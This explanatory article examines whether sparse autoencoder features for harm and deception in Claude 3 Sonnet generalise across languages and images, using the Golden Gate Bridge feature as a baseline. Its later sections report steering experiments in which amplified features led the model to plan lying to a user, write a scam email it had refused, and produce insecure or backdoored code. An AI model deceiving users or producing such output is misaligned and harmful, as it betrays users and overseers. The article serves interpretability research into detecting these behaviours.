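# Do sparse autoencoder features for harm and deception respond to the same concept across languages and images?

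## What sparse autoencoder features are, and what it means for one to be shared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into separate components called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular city, a kind of programming error or a flattering tone. This makes them useful in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

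In May 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), reported features that are active on the same thing in several languages and in photographs, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and also features whose labels mention harm or deception. Together, these findings don't establish that the model has a single concept of betrayal, for example, that it applies across languages and media. Stories of betrayal share much of their subject matter wherever people tell them, so a feature that tracked only the subject matter would also respond to English, Spanish and photographs. Distinguishing a feature for betrayal from one for its usual subject matter requires additional methods.

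### From text and images to vectors

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and the language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. The running total at a given token after a given layer is the residual stream at that point. Layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the word "camera" can reflect what the text has already said about where the camera is and who put it there.

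*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses a small model from Google's Gemma family that has 34 layers. Its residual stream holds a vector of 2,560 numbers for each token at each layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,400 vectors.

A model that accepts images must also convert them to vectors. In a common design, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each, and another learned step converts those vectors to the width of the text vectors. The image vectors then join the text vectors in the sequence, and the layers add to both in the same way. An image therefore also produces vectors in the residual stream, and a researcher can run an SAE on them even if the SAE was trained only on text.

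These vectors are hard to read by looking at single neurons, the individual units inside the layers, because a typical neuron is active in several unrelated contexts. If a neuron is active on legal citations, Korean text and recipes, for example, an observer can learn very little from its activity on a new sentence. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. A network with more things to represent than dimensions could give each thing one of these nearly perpendicular directions, and any single neuron would then contribute to many of them. Templeton and colleagues build on this hypothesis, though they concede that it has had little testing.

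### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector

If meanings are directions, the task is to find the directions. An SAE has two parts. Write $x$ for one residual-stream vector. The encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ is a learned number, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

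$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned offset. The whole set of features is the dictionary. It is much larger than the vector it describes: dictionaries run from a few thousand features to tens of millions. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small on average over a great many vectors:

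$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature and so favors solutions that use few features at a time. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

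A toy case with three dimensions and a dictionary of four features shows the arithmetic. Let $x = (2.1,\ 1.86,\ 2.48)$, let the offset be zero and let $\lambda = 0.2$. Suppose the encoder gives feature 1 a strength of 2, feature 2 a strength of 3, and the other two features zero. With $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, both of length one, the decoder produces

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 3\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (2,\ 1.8,\ 2.4).$$

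The reconstruction misses by $(0.1,\ 0.06,\ 0.08)$, which gives an error of 0.02. The penalty is $0.2 \times (2 + 3) = 1$, so the loss is 1.02. Strengths of 2.1 and 3.1 would rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty would rise to 1.04, so the slightly wrong reconstruction has the lower loss. Researchers call this side effect of the penalty shrinkage, and some newer SAEs avoid it by enforcing sparsity in other ways. JumpReLU SAEs set to zero any strength below a learned threshold, and TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

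Any analysis that works through features misses whatever the reconstruction leaves out, as Qian and Scherrer note. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so whether a given feature matches a human concept has to be tested separately.

### How a feature gets its name

A new feature has only a number. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a second language model usually writes the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure in which an explainer model gets 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked and proposes a description. A scorer model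 then gets the description and fresh excerpts, and predicts which of them activate the feature.

A feature's label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly tend to be specific but miss its weaker activity, while labels based on a sample across all strengths can be too broad to be informative. If a harm feature's strongest excerpts describe stalking and its weaker ones describe ordinary security equipment, the first method could yield "covert surveillance" and the second "cameras and monitoring".

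A feature's name is a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the feature. They ask for tests on unseen text, including hard negatives, which are inputs that closely resemble the concept but fall outside it.

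### Three ways to test the name

Specificity is how reliably the named concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the named concept is present. As conditional probabilities:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})$$

"Specificity" here means what medical statistics calls positive predictive value. To measure it, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages that activate a feature from 0 (the feature's label is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text on which the feature is active). A feature can be specific when strongly active and vague when weakly active.

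Sensitivity is harder to measure, because a collection of passages that activate a feature leaves out the ones the feature missed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a feature labelled "harmful requests". Studying it can reveal how the model handles harmful requests in general if it is active on all of them, but much less if it is active on only an arbitrary portion. Their method shows a language model 15 activating excerpts, has it write ten new texts of the same sort, and counts how many activate the feature. The method doesn't use the label, so a bad label cannot lower the score. However, the score measures sensitivity to whatever the excerpts have in common, which may differ from the concept in the label.

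A known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. When a dictionary has both a general feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra, the sparsity penalty favours activating only the narrower one on text about algebra. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Similarly, a general feature could be inactive on a Spanish sentence because a more specific feature is active instead.

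Steering tests a different thing, namely what happens to the model's output when a researcher sets the feature to a chosen strength $c$ while the model runs. The standard edit is

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

and it leaves the reconstruction error in place, so that any change in output comes from the feature and not from the SAE's imperfect copy. In the toy case, setting feature 2 from 3 to 0 turns $(2.1,\ 1.86,\ 2.48)$ into $(2.1,\ 0.06,\ 0.08)$. Later layers then continue from the edited vector. If strengthening a "scam email" feature makes the model write scam emails, the label has passed a test that reading passages could never supply.

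Even so, a successful edit does not prove that the unedited model uses the feature in that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from earlier work in which a direction mixes two components. The first correlates with the concept but does not affect the output, while the second can affect the output but is normally inactive. Editing along the mixed direction activates the second component and changes the answer through a route the model does not otherwise use. A failed edit does not prove that a feature is unused either, because removing a feature the model does use may change nothing if other features carry the same information.

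### Topic, concept or evaluation

An invented example uses two scenes. In the first, a landlord has hidden a camera in the smoke detector of a room he rents out. In the second, the owner of a rented flat has mounted a camera in plain view above the front door and told the tenants about it. Each scene appears as an English sentence, a Spanish sentence and a photograph, which makes six inputs.

A feature is shared across the three formats of a scene if the same dictionary entry is active on all of them. This test needs a threshold, because very weak activity may mean little, and controls, because some features are active on a great many images regardless of their content. If a feature passes this test for the hidden camera scene, there are at least three possible explanations.

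On the topic account, the feature tracks subject matter that usually accompanies wrongdoing, here something like cameras in rented homes, so it should be active on all six inputs. On the concept account, the feature tracks covert filming as a kind of wrongdoing and excludes innocent cases on the same topic. It should therefore be active on the three versions of the hidden camera and inactive on the three versions of the openly installed one. The two accounts make different predictions only for the openly installed camera, so testing the hidden camera in French or as a drawing as well would not distinguish them.

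Ordinary specificity scores can hide this difference because people rarely write about cameras that everyone knows are there. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pure topic feature is active on 100 passages about cameras in rented homes, and that 92 of them describe covert filming. Under the label "covert filming" the feature scores 0.92 for specificity, although it doesn't distinguish covert filming from open filming. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its score would drop to about 0.5. Hard negatives are therefore especially important for harm features. One pair of scenes is not enough, since a feature for concealed objects of any kind would pass the camera test even though it has nothing to do with wrongdoing. To rule this out, a researcher would add examples of innocent concealment, such as a camera that a biologist hides in a hedge to film foxes.

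According to the evaluation account, the feature also carries the judgment that the conduct is wrong, and the model uses it that way. Both this account and the concept account predict the same activation pattern on the six inputs, so deciding between them requires evidence of what the model does with the feature. In the simpler case of sentiment, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish three claims, each of which needs its own test. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, be used to steer it, or mediate the model's own decision about it.

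One such test for the camera example is to weaken the feature, then ask the model what is in the smoke detector and whether the landlord has done wrong. If both answers change, the edit may have removed the information that there is a hidden camera, leaving the model no basis for calling the landlord's conduct wrong. The result would be more informative if the model still described the hidden camera correctly but no longer called it wrong. Strengthening the feature should also lead the model to call the openly installed camera wrong while still describing it as open and known to the tenants.

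| Account | Hidden camera, all three formats | Openly installed camera, all three formats | Steering the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Active | Active | Shifts what the model talks about |
| Concept | Active | Inactive | Shifts whether the model treats the filming as covert, and its verdict along with that |
| Evaluation | Active | Inactive | Shifts the verdict while the description of the scene stays the same |

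A real feature may not fit a single row. If its strength is 8 on the hidden camera and 3 on the open one, the account it seems to support depends on the threshold chosen. A feature might also distinguish the two scenes in English and Spanish but be equally active on both photographs, perhaps because a photograph shows a lens far more clearly than it shows whether anyone agreed to be filmed. The usual criterion would count this feature as shared across all three formats, but it would fit the concept account only in text. To show that a concept of wrongdoing carries over to images, researchers therefore need to test images of the innocent case too.

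## Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024: one feature for a bridge in several languages and in photographs

The Golden Gate Bridge is an easier test case than a hidden camera because it is a single object with a famous name, and recognising it doesn't require judging whether anyone has done wrong. Templeton and colleagues used it as their most detailed example of a feature that responds to the same thing across languages and in both text and images. They published their paper online on 21 May 2024 and posted it to arXiv in May 2026.

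### Three dictionaries trained only on text

The researchers studied Claude 3 Sonnet as Anthropic released it in March 2024, after its training as an assistant. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three SAEs on the recorded vectors.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Features left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
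| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

A feature counted as dead if it was inactive on all 10 million tokens in a sample. Many dead features are probably failures of training, though a feature for something extremely rare would also count as dead. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest dictionary, that is fewer than one in 40,000 of the features that were not dead.

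The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the vectors. On the usual definition, with $\bar{x}$ as the average vector, this means

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2} \geq 0.65,$$

so up to 35% of the variation lies outside anything the features can describe.

The size of a dictionary affects which features it contains. A single San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. Whether a concept has its own feature also depends on how often it appears in the training data. A concept that appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens had an even chance of having one in the 34M dictionary. That dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. The bridge feature also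 comes from the 34M dictionary, and the bridge is famous enough that a dedicated feature is unsurprising.

The SAEs were trained only on text, so photographs were a new kind of input for them. The training text included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

### How specific the bridge feature is in ordinary text

To measure specificity, the researchers drew roughly 1,000 activations of the feature from the SAE's training text and had Claude 3 Opus score them from 0 to 3. A score of 1 means that the passage is only vaguely related to the label, or that the related text is not near the active token. A 2 means that the active token is loosely related to the label, or that nearby text is related to it. The researchers also checked some of the scores by hand. When the feature activated strongly, essentially all the passages referred to the bridge. At weaker activations the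 scores were lower, and the passages included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

Some outside readers thought the feature's name was an overstatement. Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, pointed out that when the feature activates at its median strength, it is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, read the same plots and would trust the features only at activations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few reach.

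Templeton and colleagues had anticipated the objection in part. They don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they argue that the strongest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. A commenter on Aizi's post suggested a compromise, which is to weight each activation by its strength. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feature has 100 activations: 60 of strength 0.05 on unrelated text, 30 of strength 0.2 on other landmarks, and 10 of strength 0.9 on the bridge. Counting each activation equally, specificity is 0.10. Weighting by strength gives

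$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{60 \times 0.05 + 30 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0.9} = \frac{9}{18} = 0.5,$$

and ignoring everything below 0.4 gives 1.0.

All three numbers describe the same feature. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature well when it is strongly active, so a fair test with other languages and images has to look for strong activity too. If the feature were only weakly active on a Korean sentence, the sentence might be about Alcatraz rather than the bridge.

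### Six first sentences from Wikipedia

For the language test, the researchers took the first sentence of the Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek Wikipedia articles about the bridge and removed any English in parentheses. In all six sentences, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

With about 12 million live features, it is not a coincidence that the same one ranked first six times. Shared spelling cannot explain it either, because the Korean and Greek sentences transliterate "Golden Gate", while the Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese ones translate it. The model must therefore connect these names by the middle layer.

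It is harder to tell how specific the feature is to the Golden Gate Bridge. The opening of an encyclopedia article about the bridge also mentions San Francisco, the strait and the type of bridge, so a feature for San Francisco landmarks in general would be active on it too. The English scores are evidence against this reading, but the paper reports no comparable sentence in another language about, for example, the Bay Bridge, the city's other large bridge.

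The same researchers ran a test of this kind on a different feature. This feature, from the 1M dictionary, was active on Python code with a variable misspelled as "rihgt" and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It was inactive on English walking directions with the same misspelling, but active on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling. These comparisons rule out a feature for typos and support the label "code error". The one with walking directions resembles the comparison between the hidden camera and the openly installed one, because it keeps a surface detail and changes the category.

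### The bridge and the word "bridge"

A feature can also be multilingual because it is active on a word and its translations. Templeton and colleagues list the five features with the highest activation on the token "Bridge" in the English phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge":

1. the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself;
2. a feature for the word "bridge" in multiple languages, including Russian;
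3. a feature for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate";
4. a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges across languages, as in the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke";
5. a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

There is evidence that three of these five features activate in several languages, but that activity means something different for each feature. If the labels are right, a Russian sentence about an unnamed village footbridge should activate the general word feature strongly and the Golden Gate Bridge feature weakly or not at all. A sentence that describes the Golden Gate Bridge without using any word for "bridge" should do the reverse.

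A feature for wrongdoing might respond only to a word and its translations, which is an even simpler possibility than the topic account. A feature labelled "betrayal" that worked this way would be active on the English "betray" and the Spanish "traicionar". It would also be active on "she never betrayed anyone", and it could be inactive on a story in which a man sells his friend's secret but nobody uses the word. Testing the feature in twenty languages wouldn't reveal this if every test sentence contained the word. Researchers would need sentences that deny a betrayal and stories that describe one without naming it.

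### Finding the feature in a photograph

Photographs help with this problem because a picture of a bridge usually contains no word for it. The bridge feature was active on photographs of the bridge, and the three other features examined alongside it, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, were also active on relevant images.

Finding the features that matter in an image took an extra step. Features that are active on images of all kinds could crowd the top of the list for any photograph. The researchers therefore ran a second, unrelated picture through the model, a photograph of the singer Taylor Swift, and removed every feature that was active on it. In the notation of the previous section, they kept the features $i$ for which

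$$f_i(\text{bridge photo}) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f_i(\text{Swift photo}) = 0,$$

and ranked the remaining ones by their strength on the bridge photograph. (Here $f_i$ stands for a feature's activity on the image as a whole.)

The Golden Gate Bridge feature came first. In text, the next two features are active on places and things in San Francisco and on the city's phone numbers. A feature for descriptions of landmarks and nature trails came fourth.

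This is good evidence that the image and text vectors have something in common, because the SAE learned its directions from text alone. It also shows that an image can readily activate features for associated subjects. A photograph of the bridge normally contains no phone number, so the San Francisco features were presumably active because of the place it shows. The bridge feature ranked first in the filtered list, which suggests that the model also represents the particular bridge, but this result is weaker than the one for the Wikipedia sentences, which needed no filter.

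A picture of Taylor Swift can test whether a feature responds to images in general, but it cannot rule out a feature for suspension bridges, coastal scenery or large red structures. A photograph of another bridge would test whether the feature responds specifically to the Golden Gate Bridge. Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge would be a demanding choice because it is also a red suspension bridge over water. For a harm feature, the equivalent control is a photograph of the innocent case, such as an openly installed camera.

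The researchers also chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, a free online media library, and say that the images are not a random sample. The 1,000 scored activations came from text. There is therefore no figure for how often the bridge feature is active on pictures of something else, or for how well the SAE reconstructs image vectors.

### Turning the feature up

To test steering, the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength at every token. The model began to identify itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked about its physical form. The company then put a steered version online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's notice for this demonstration, reports that the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how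 to spend ten dollars, and that it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

The effect matches the label closely, even though the researchers chose the label by looking only at what activates the feature. But the edit was very large. Templeton and colleagues usually had to steer a feature beyond its observed range to get interesting results, while at around a hundred times the observed maximum the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that large edits are necessary because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, and steering changes only one of them. The test therefore shows that the direction can push the model towards talking about the bridge, but it gives much less information about what the feature does at normal strength. The published steering examples for this feature are also in English,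 so they don't show that the model relies on the feature when it processes Korean text or a photograph.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a feature can be the most active one on a Greek sentence and still have little effect on what the model writes next. The researchers gave the model a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which is Sacramento. They then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, had one of the five largest effects but was only the 70th most active. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its effect was 0.12.

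### How many features are like this

Anthropic's announcement describes features for cities, people, chemical elements and other subjects as "multimodal and multilingual". The paper's abstract also applies this description to the features in general, but its introduction limits it to "many" of them. Neither document reports how many features are active in several languages or on images, though the paper's appendix lists dozens of further features with their labels.

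The researchers compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons and found the features much easier to interpret. They report no similar test of whether randomly chosen features respond across languages. They chose the four features they scored for specificity because these had straightforward interpretations. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*, objected that the work relied on illustrative and cherry-picked examples. His main concern was whether SAEs are useful for safety, but the objection applies equally to the claim about languages. The bridge example shows convincingly that shared features exist, but it can't show what fraction of the dictionary they make up.

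Sharing across languages appears to have limits. Features for basic elements of Python code were also active on related languages such as Java, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. The researchers suggested that more abstract features might cover more programming languages, but the code error feature was their only concrete example at the time.

Sensitivity is the other large gap. Templeton and colleagues call the Wikipedia sentences a basic check and leave proper measurement to future work, partly because generating text about a concept without bias is difficult. Tian and colleagues later found that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity and that, across seven types of SAE, average sensitivity declined as dictionaries grew. This makes the gap more serious for the bridge feature, which comes from a very large dictionary. The six test sentences all formally defined the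 bridge by name. The feature might not activate on a passing mention in a Korean novel or a Greek tourist's complaint about the fog.

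## Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024: the harm and deception features

Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge feature on sentences in six languages besides English and on a photograph. They report no test in a second human language for any feature whose label mentions harm or deception, though two of these features, both with labels from computer security, were active on images. Anthropic's announcement describes features for entities as multimodal and multilingual, but doesn't say this of the more abstract features it introduces next, including one for conversations about keeping secrets.

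The paper's appendix lists about 90 features that might matter for safety, with short descriptions mostly written by Claude. Ten are under the heading "Deception and social manipulation". Other parts of the list include a feature for betrayal and double-crossing and one for monitoring someone without their knowledge, which is very close to the invented example of the hidden camera. The main text examines a handful of features more closely, but for most of the list, the published evidence is a description and a collection of passages.

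| Feature | Other languages | Images | Innocent or near-miss case | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | Python, C and Scheme | None reported | Typo in English prose | Invents or overlooks errors |
| Unsafe code | None reported | People bypassing security measures | Secure code, in the search for the feature | Writes insecure code |
| Backdoor | None reported | Hidden cameras and similar devices | None reported | Writes a backdoor |
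| Secrecy | None reported | None reported | None reported | Plans to lie to the user |
| Manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time | None reported | None reported | None reported | No individual example |
| Scam emails | None reported | None reported | None reported | Writes a message it had refused to write |
| General harm | None reported | None reported | None reported | None; estimated effect on a refusal |

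### What a good control looks like

The code error feature has the best controls. It was active on a misspelling in code but not in English prose, and also on a function call to repeat a word minus one times. The passages that activate it include array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and assertions that 1 equals 2. These share little vocabulary, so a feature for particular words would not explain them. Aizi criticised how the researchers named their features but singled this one out for praise. In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2024) found the evidence highly suggestive but wanted more than one example of each kind.

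Steering the feature changed how the model handled code. At three times the feature's observed maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, it predicted the output a faulty program would have produced without its fault. (The encoder never produces negative strengths, but a researcher can subtract a multiple of the feature's direction.) In the positive case, the program was correct and only the model's verdict changed, which resembles what the evaluation account predicts for wrongdoing. The negative case is harder to interpret because steering may have changed the verdict, or it may have made the model read "rihgt" as "right", leaving no fault to judge.

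Another code feature passed a stricter test. It was active on a function named "bar" when that function added two numbers, and inactive when a function of the same name multiplied them. When "bar" instead called another function, the feature was active only if that other function added. The name and general subject were the same in each pair, so the feature had to depend on what the function did. With the feature set to five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

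The researchers turned to code because it allows precise statements about what is correct. Deception is harder to define precisely, but similar tests are possible. Suppose that in three versions of a story, a man tells his sister in the same words that their father's watch is in the drawer. In the first, the watch is there. In the second, he sold it last week. In the third, a burglar has taken it without his knowledge. A deception feature should be active only on the second version, while a feature for false statements would also be active on the third.

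The paper reports no test like this for any deception feature. Its search methods come closest. The researchers often looked for features that were active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a set of negative prompts. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for example about AIs pretending to be good. But the paper doesn't give the negative prompts for the deception features, so readers can't tell whether they were closely related to deception or unrelated to it. If they were unrelated, such as a question about the weather, this search would still leave many features for gossip, crime fiction and family quarrels.

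### Unsafe code and people bypassing security

The unsafe code feature did have a close contrast in text. To find it, the researchers took a small set of secure and vulnerable programs and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them from the activity of the features. Such a classifier computes a score

$$s = c + \sum_i v_i\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ on a program, $v_i$ is a learned weight and $c$ is a learned offset. A feature with a large weight helps to separate the two groups. Because both groups consist of code, a feature for programming in general would be of little use.

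This contrast helped to select the feature, and a selection is weaker evidence than a test on new programs. If each of the dictionary's 1,048,576 features were active or inactive on every program at random, with equal probability, and the set had only 20 programs, the expected number of features that were active on exactly the vulnerable ones would be

$$1{,}048{,}576 \times 2^{-20} = 1.$$

The arithmetic shows why a feature picked from a million candidates needs to be tested on new data, although real features don't behave like coin tosses and the figure of 20 is invented. The paper gives no score for this feature on programs that weren't used in the search.

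In a steering experiment with the feature set to five times its observed maximum, the model wrote a short C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. Without steering, it handled both correctly. The task was the same in both cases, so steering changed the code's safety but not its subject. This favours the concept account over the topic account, although a feature for careless programming could have had the same effect.

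The feature was active on images of people bypassing security measures. This is striking because the SAE was trained only on text, and a person getting past a barrier looks nothing like a memory error in C. A feature for programming or computers would not explain this response, but a feature for security in general might, because a picture of someone defeating a lock or gate also shows the lock or gate. Testing that explanation requires a control picture of the same gate with someone walking through it after showing a pass.

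The researchers had a tool for finding images that strongly activate a given feature, and they presumably used it on their hand-picked collection. The result would support the concept account if that collection included many innocent pictures of guards, gates and locks, and those pictures ranked low. If it included none, the result can't show whether the feature responds to such pictures. The paper doesn't describe the collection in enough detail to tell which was the case.

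### Backdoors, hidden cameras and a necklace

A software backdoor is a concealed way into a system. The appendix describes the backdoor feature as "Discussion of backdoors in code", but the images that activated it showed physical objects: hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers, which record what someone types, and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The feature's range is wider than its label. Its activation on each kind of image also has a simpler explanation that a control could test.

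| Image | What else might activate the feature | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden camera | Cameras | A camera in plain view |
| Hidden audio recorder | Recording equipment | A recorder on an interviewer's desk |
| Keylogger advertisement | Words printed in the advertisement | The same advertisement with its words blurred |
| Jewellery with a USB drive | USB drives | An ordinary drive next to an ordinary necklace |

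The advertisements are the weakest evidence that text and images share features. An advertisement may well name the product and describe what it does, and a model that can read text in images could activate the feature from those words. The result would then show only that the model connects printed words with typed ones. A photograph of a hidden camera avoids this problem unless it also comes from a product page with a caption.

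The four kinds of image make it less likely that the feature is only for cameras, since it also responds to the jewellery, or only for jewellery, since it also responds to the recorders. A feature for small electronic gadgets or for concealed devices could respond to all four. A concealed device is closer to the core meaning of "backdoor", because a backdoor also gives access that other people don't know about.

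The activating images include a USB drive worn as a pendant, which someone may wear just because they like it. This suggests that the feature does not require a victim. Testing it on a biologist's camera hidden in a hedge, or on a secret drawer that contains no electronics, would show whether it responds to wrongdoing, hidden devices, or concealment in general. Until then, the images support a shared feature for something like covert devices, but provide little evidence about whether it distinguishes spying from harmless concealment.

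Steering doesn't settle the question either. Under steering, the model wrote a program that opened a port, a channel through which other computers can connect, and sent user input to it. The code included helpful comments and a variable named "socket_backdoor", a name that a programmer trying to deceive a colleague would be unlikely to choose. The result looks more like an example from a security tutorial than an attempt to hide a backdoor, so it fits the topic account at least as well as the concept account.

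### The strongest passages for deception

The remaining deception features have no images to examine, but the paper prints short extracts for several of them, chosen from the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly. These can serve as an informal test, because a feature whose extracts include innocent conduct responds to more than wrongdoing. Such extracts could not be dismissed as weak activity, as the vaguer passages of the bridge feature could.

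The feature labelled "Influence / manipulation" has the clearest innocent examples. One extract mentions people who have become skilled at getting into others' heads, which fits the label well. Others are about how to stay visible to a boss while working from home, the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach, and using a house party to regain a bureau chief's favour. Cooking for someone is a form of influence, but few people would call it manipulation in the wrongful sense. "Winning someone over" would describe the extracts better.

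The secrecy feature is similar. Its extracts include secret military operations and a line about blood flowing only in the shadows, but also a donation to a synagogue under a pseudonym. This fits the label, which mentions secrecy but not deceit. Strong activity on a conversation is therefore poor evidence of deception, since the conversation could be about harmless secrecy.

The extracts for the treacherous turns feature are better evidence of a feature responding to something more abstract than a topic. In one, a company buys another and then changes what it promised. In another, a platform introduces advertisements once it becomes dominant. A third warns that a prosecutor can go back on his word after a suspect admits the charges, and in a fourth a speaker worries that a woman will leave him as soon as things go her way. The extracts have little subject matter in common, but in each one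 someone changes course, or might, after gaining an advantage.

The appendix describes the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which leaves out the treachery. Suppose a man pretends to have forgotten his wife's birthday, then reveals a surprise party when she comes home. This story fits the appendix's label but not the other one, because he has done nothing wrong. If the feature were strongly active on it, the appendix's label would be better.

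The feature for biding time and hiding strength responds to more than the phrase "bide one's time". Three of its five printed extracts contain a form of the phrase. The other two describe the same behaviour without it: a man holds his peace for nearly ten years, and an army that is not yet strong enough has to endure a humiliation. The extracts show a recognisable strategy, often alongside revenge, but the strategy is not wrongdoing in itself. Waiting until one is strong enough can be prudent, and a people under occupation might do it for good reasons.

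Templeton and colleagues say that features in this group induce the matching behaviour, and give secrecy as an example. When the secrecy feature was set to five times its observed maximum, the model planned in a scratchpad, a space for reasoning before its answer, to lie to the user and keep a secret. So a feature that is also active on an anonymous donation can push the model towards lying. This result comes from one conversation with an exaggerated secrecy signal, so it does not justify renaming the feature "lying".

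The researchers compared this method with a simpler one that needs no SAE. It takes the average residual-stream vector on one or two examples of a concept, subtracts the average on negative examples, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activity:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{x}_{\text{negative}}.$$

They tried this on seven concepts where steering a feature had already worked. It worked about as well as the feature for two concepts and was not useful for the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. This suggests that the features capture something that a crude comparison of a few examples misses. However, the choice of concepts favoured the features, and the researchers note that simpler methods may do as well or better with more examples.

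### Scams, slurs and a refusal

According to Anthropic's announcement, the scam email feature is active when Claude reads a scam email, and presumably helps the model recognise such messages and warn people about them. In the paper's steering test, the prompt asked for an email requesting money from someone, without mentioning fraud. The unsteered model refused on the grounds that asking for money under false pretences would be unethical. With the feature set to ten times its maximum activation, the model wrote an urgent plea for a million dollars.

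Strengthening the feature weakened the refusal, though it might have been expected to make the refusal firmer if the feature carried the judgment that scams are wrong. The simplest interpretation is that the feature mainly represents the content and style of scam emails, which the model can use both to recognise one and to write one, while the judgment depends on something else. The test does not rule out that the feature carries the judgment, because an edit this large could overwhelm a judgment that the feature supports at normal strength.

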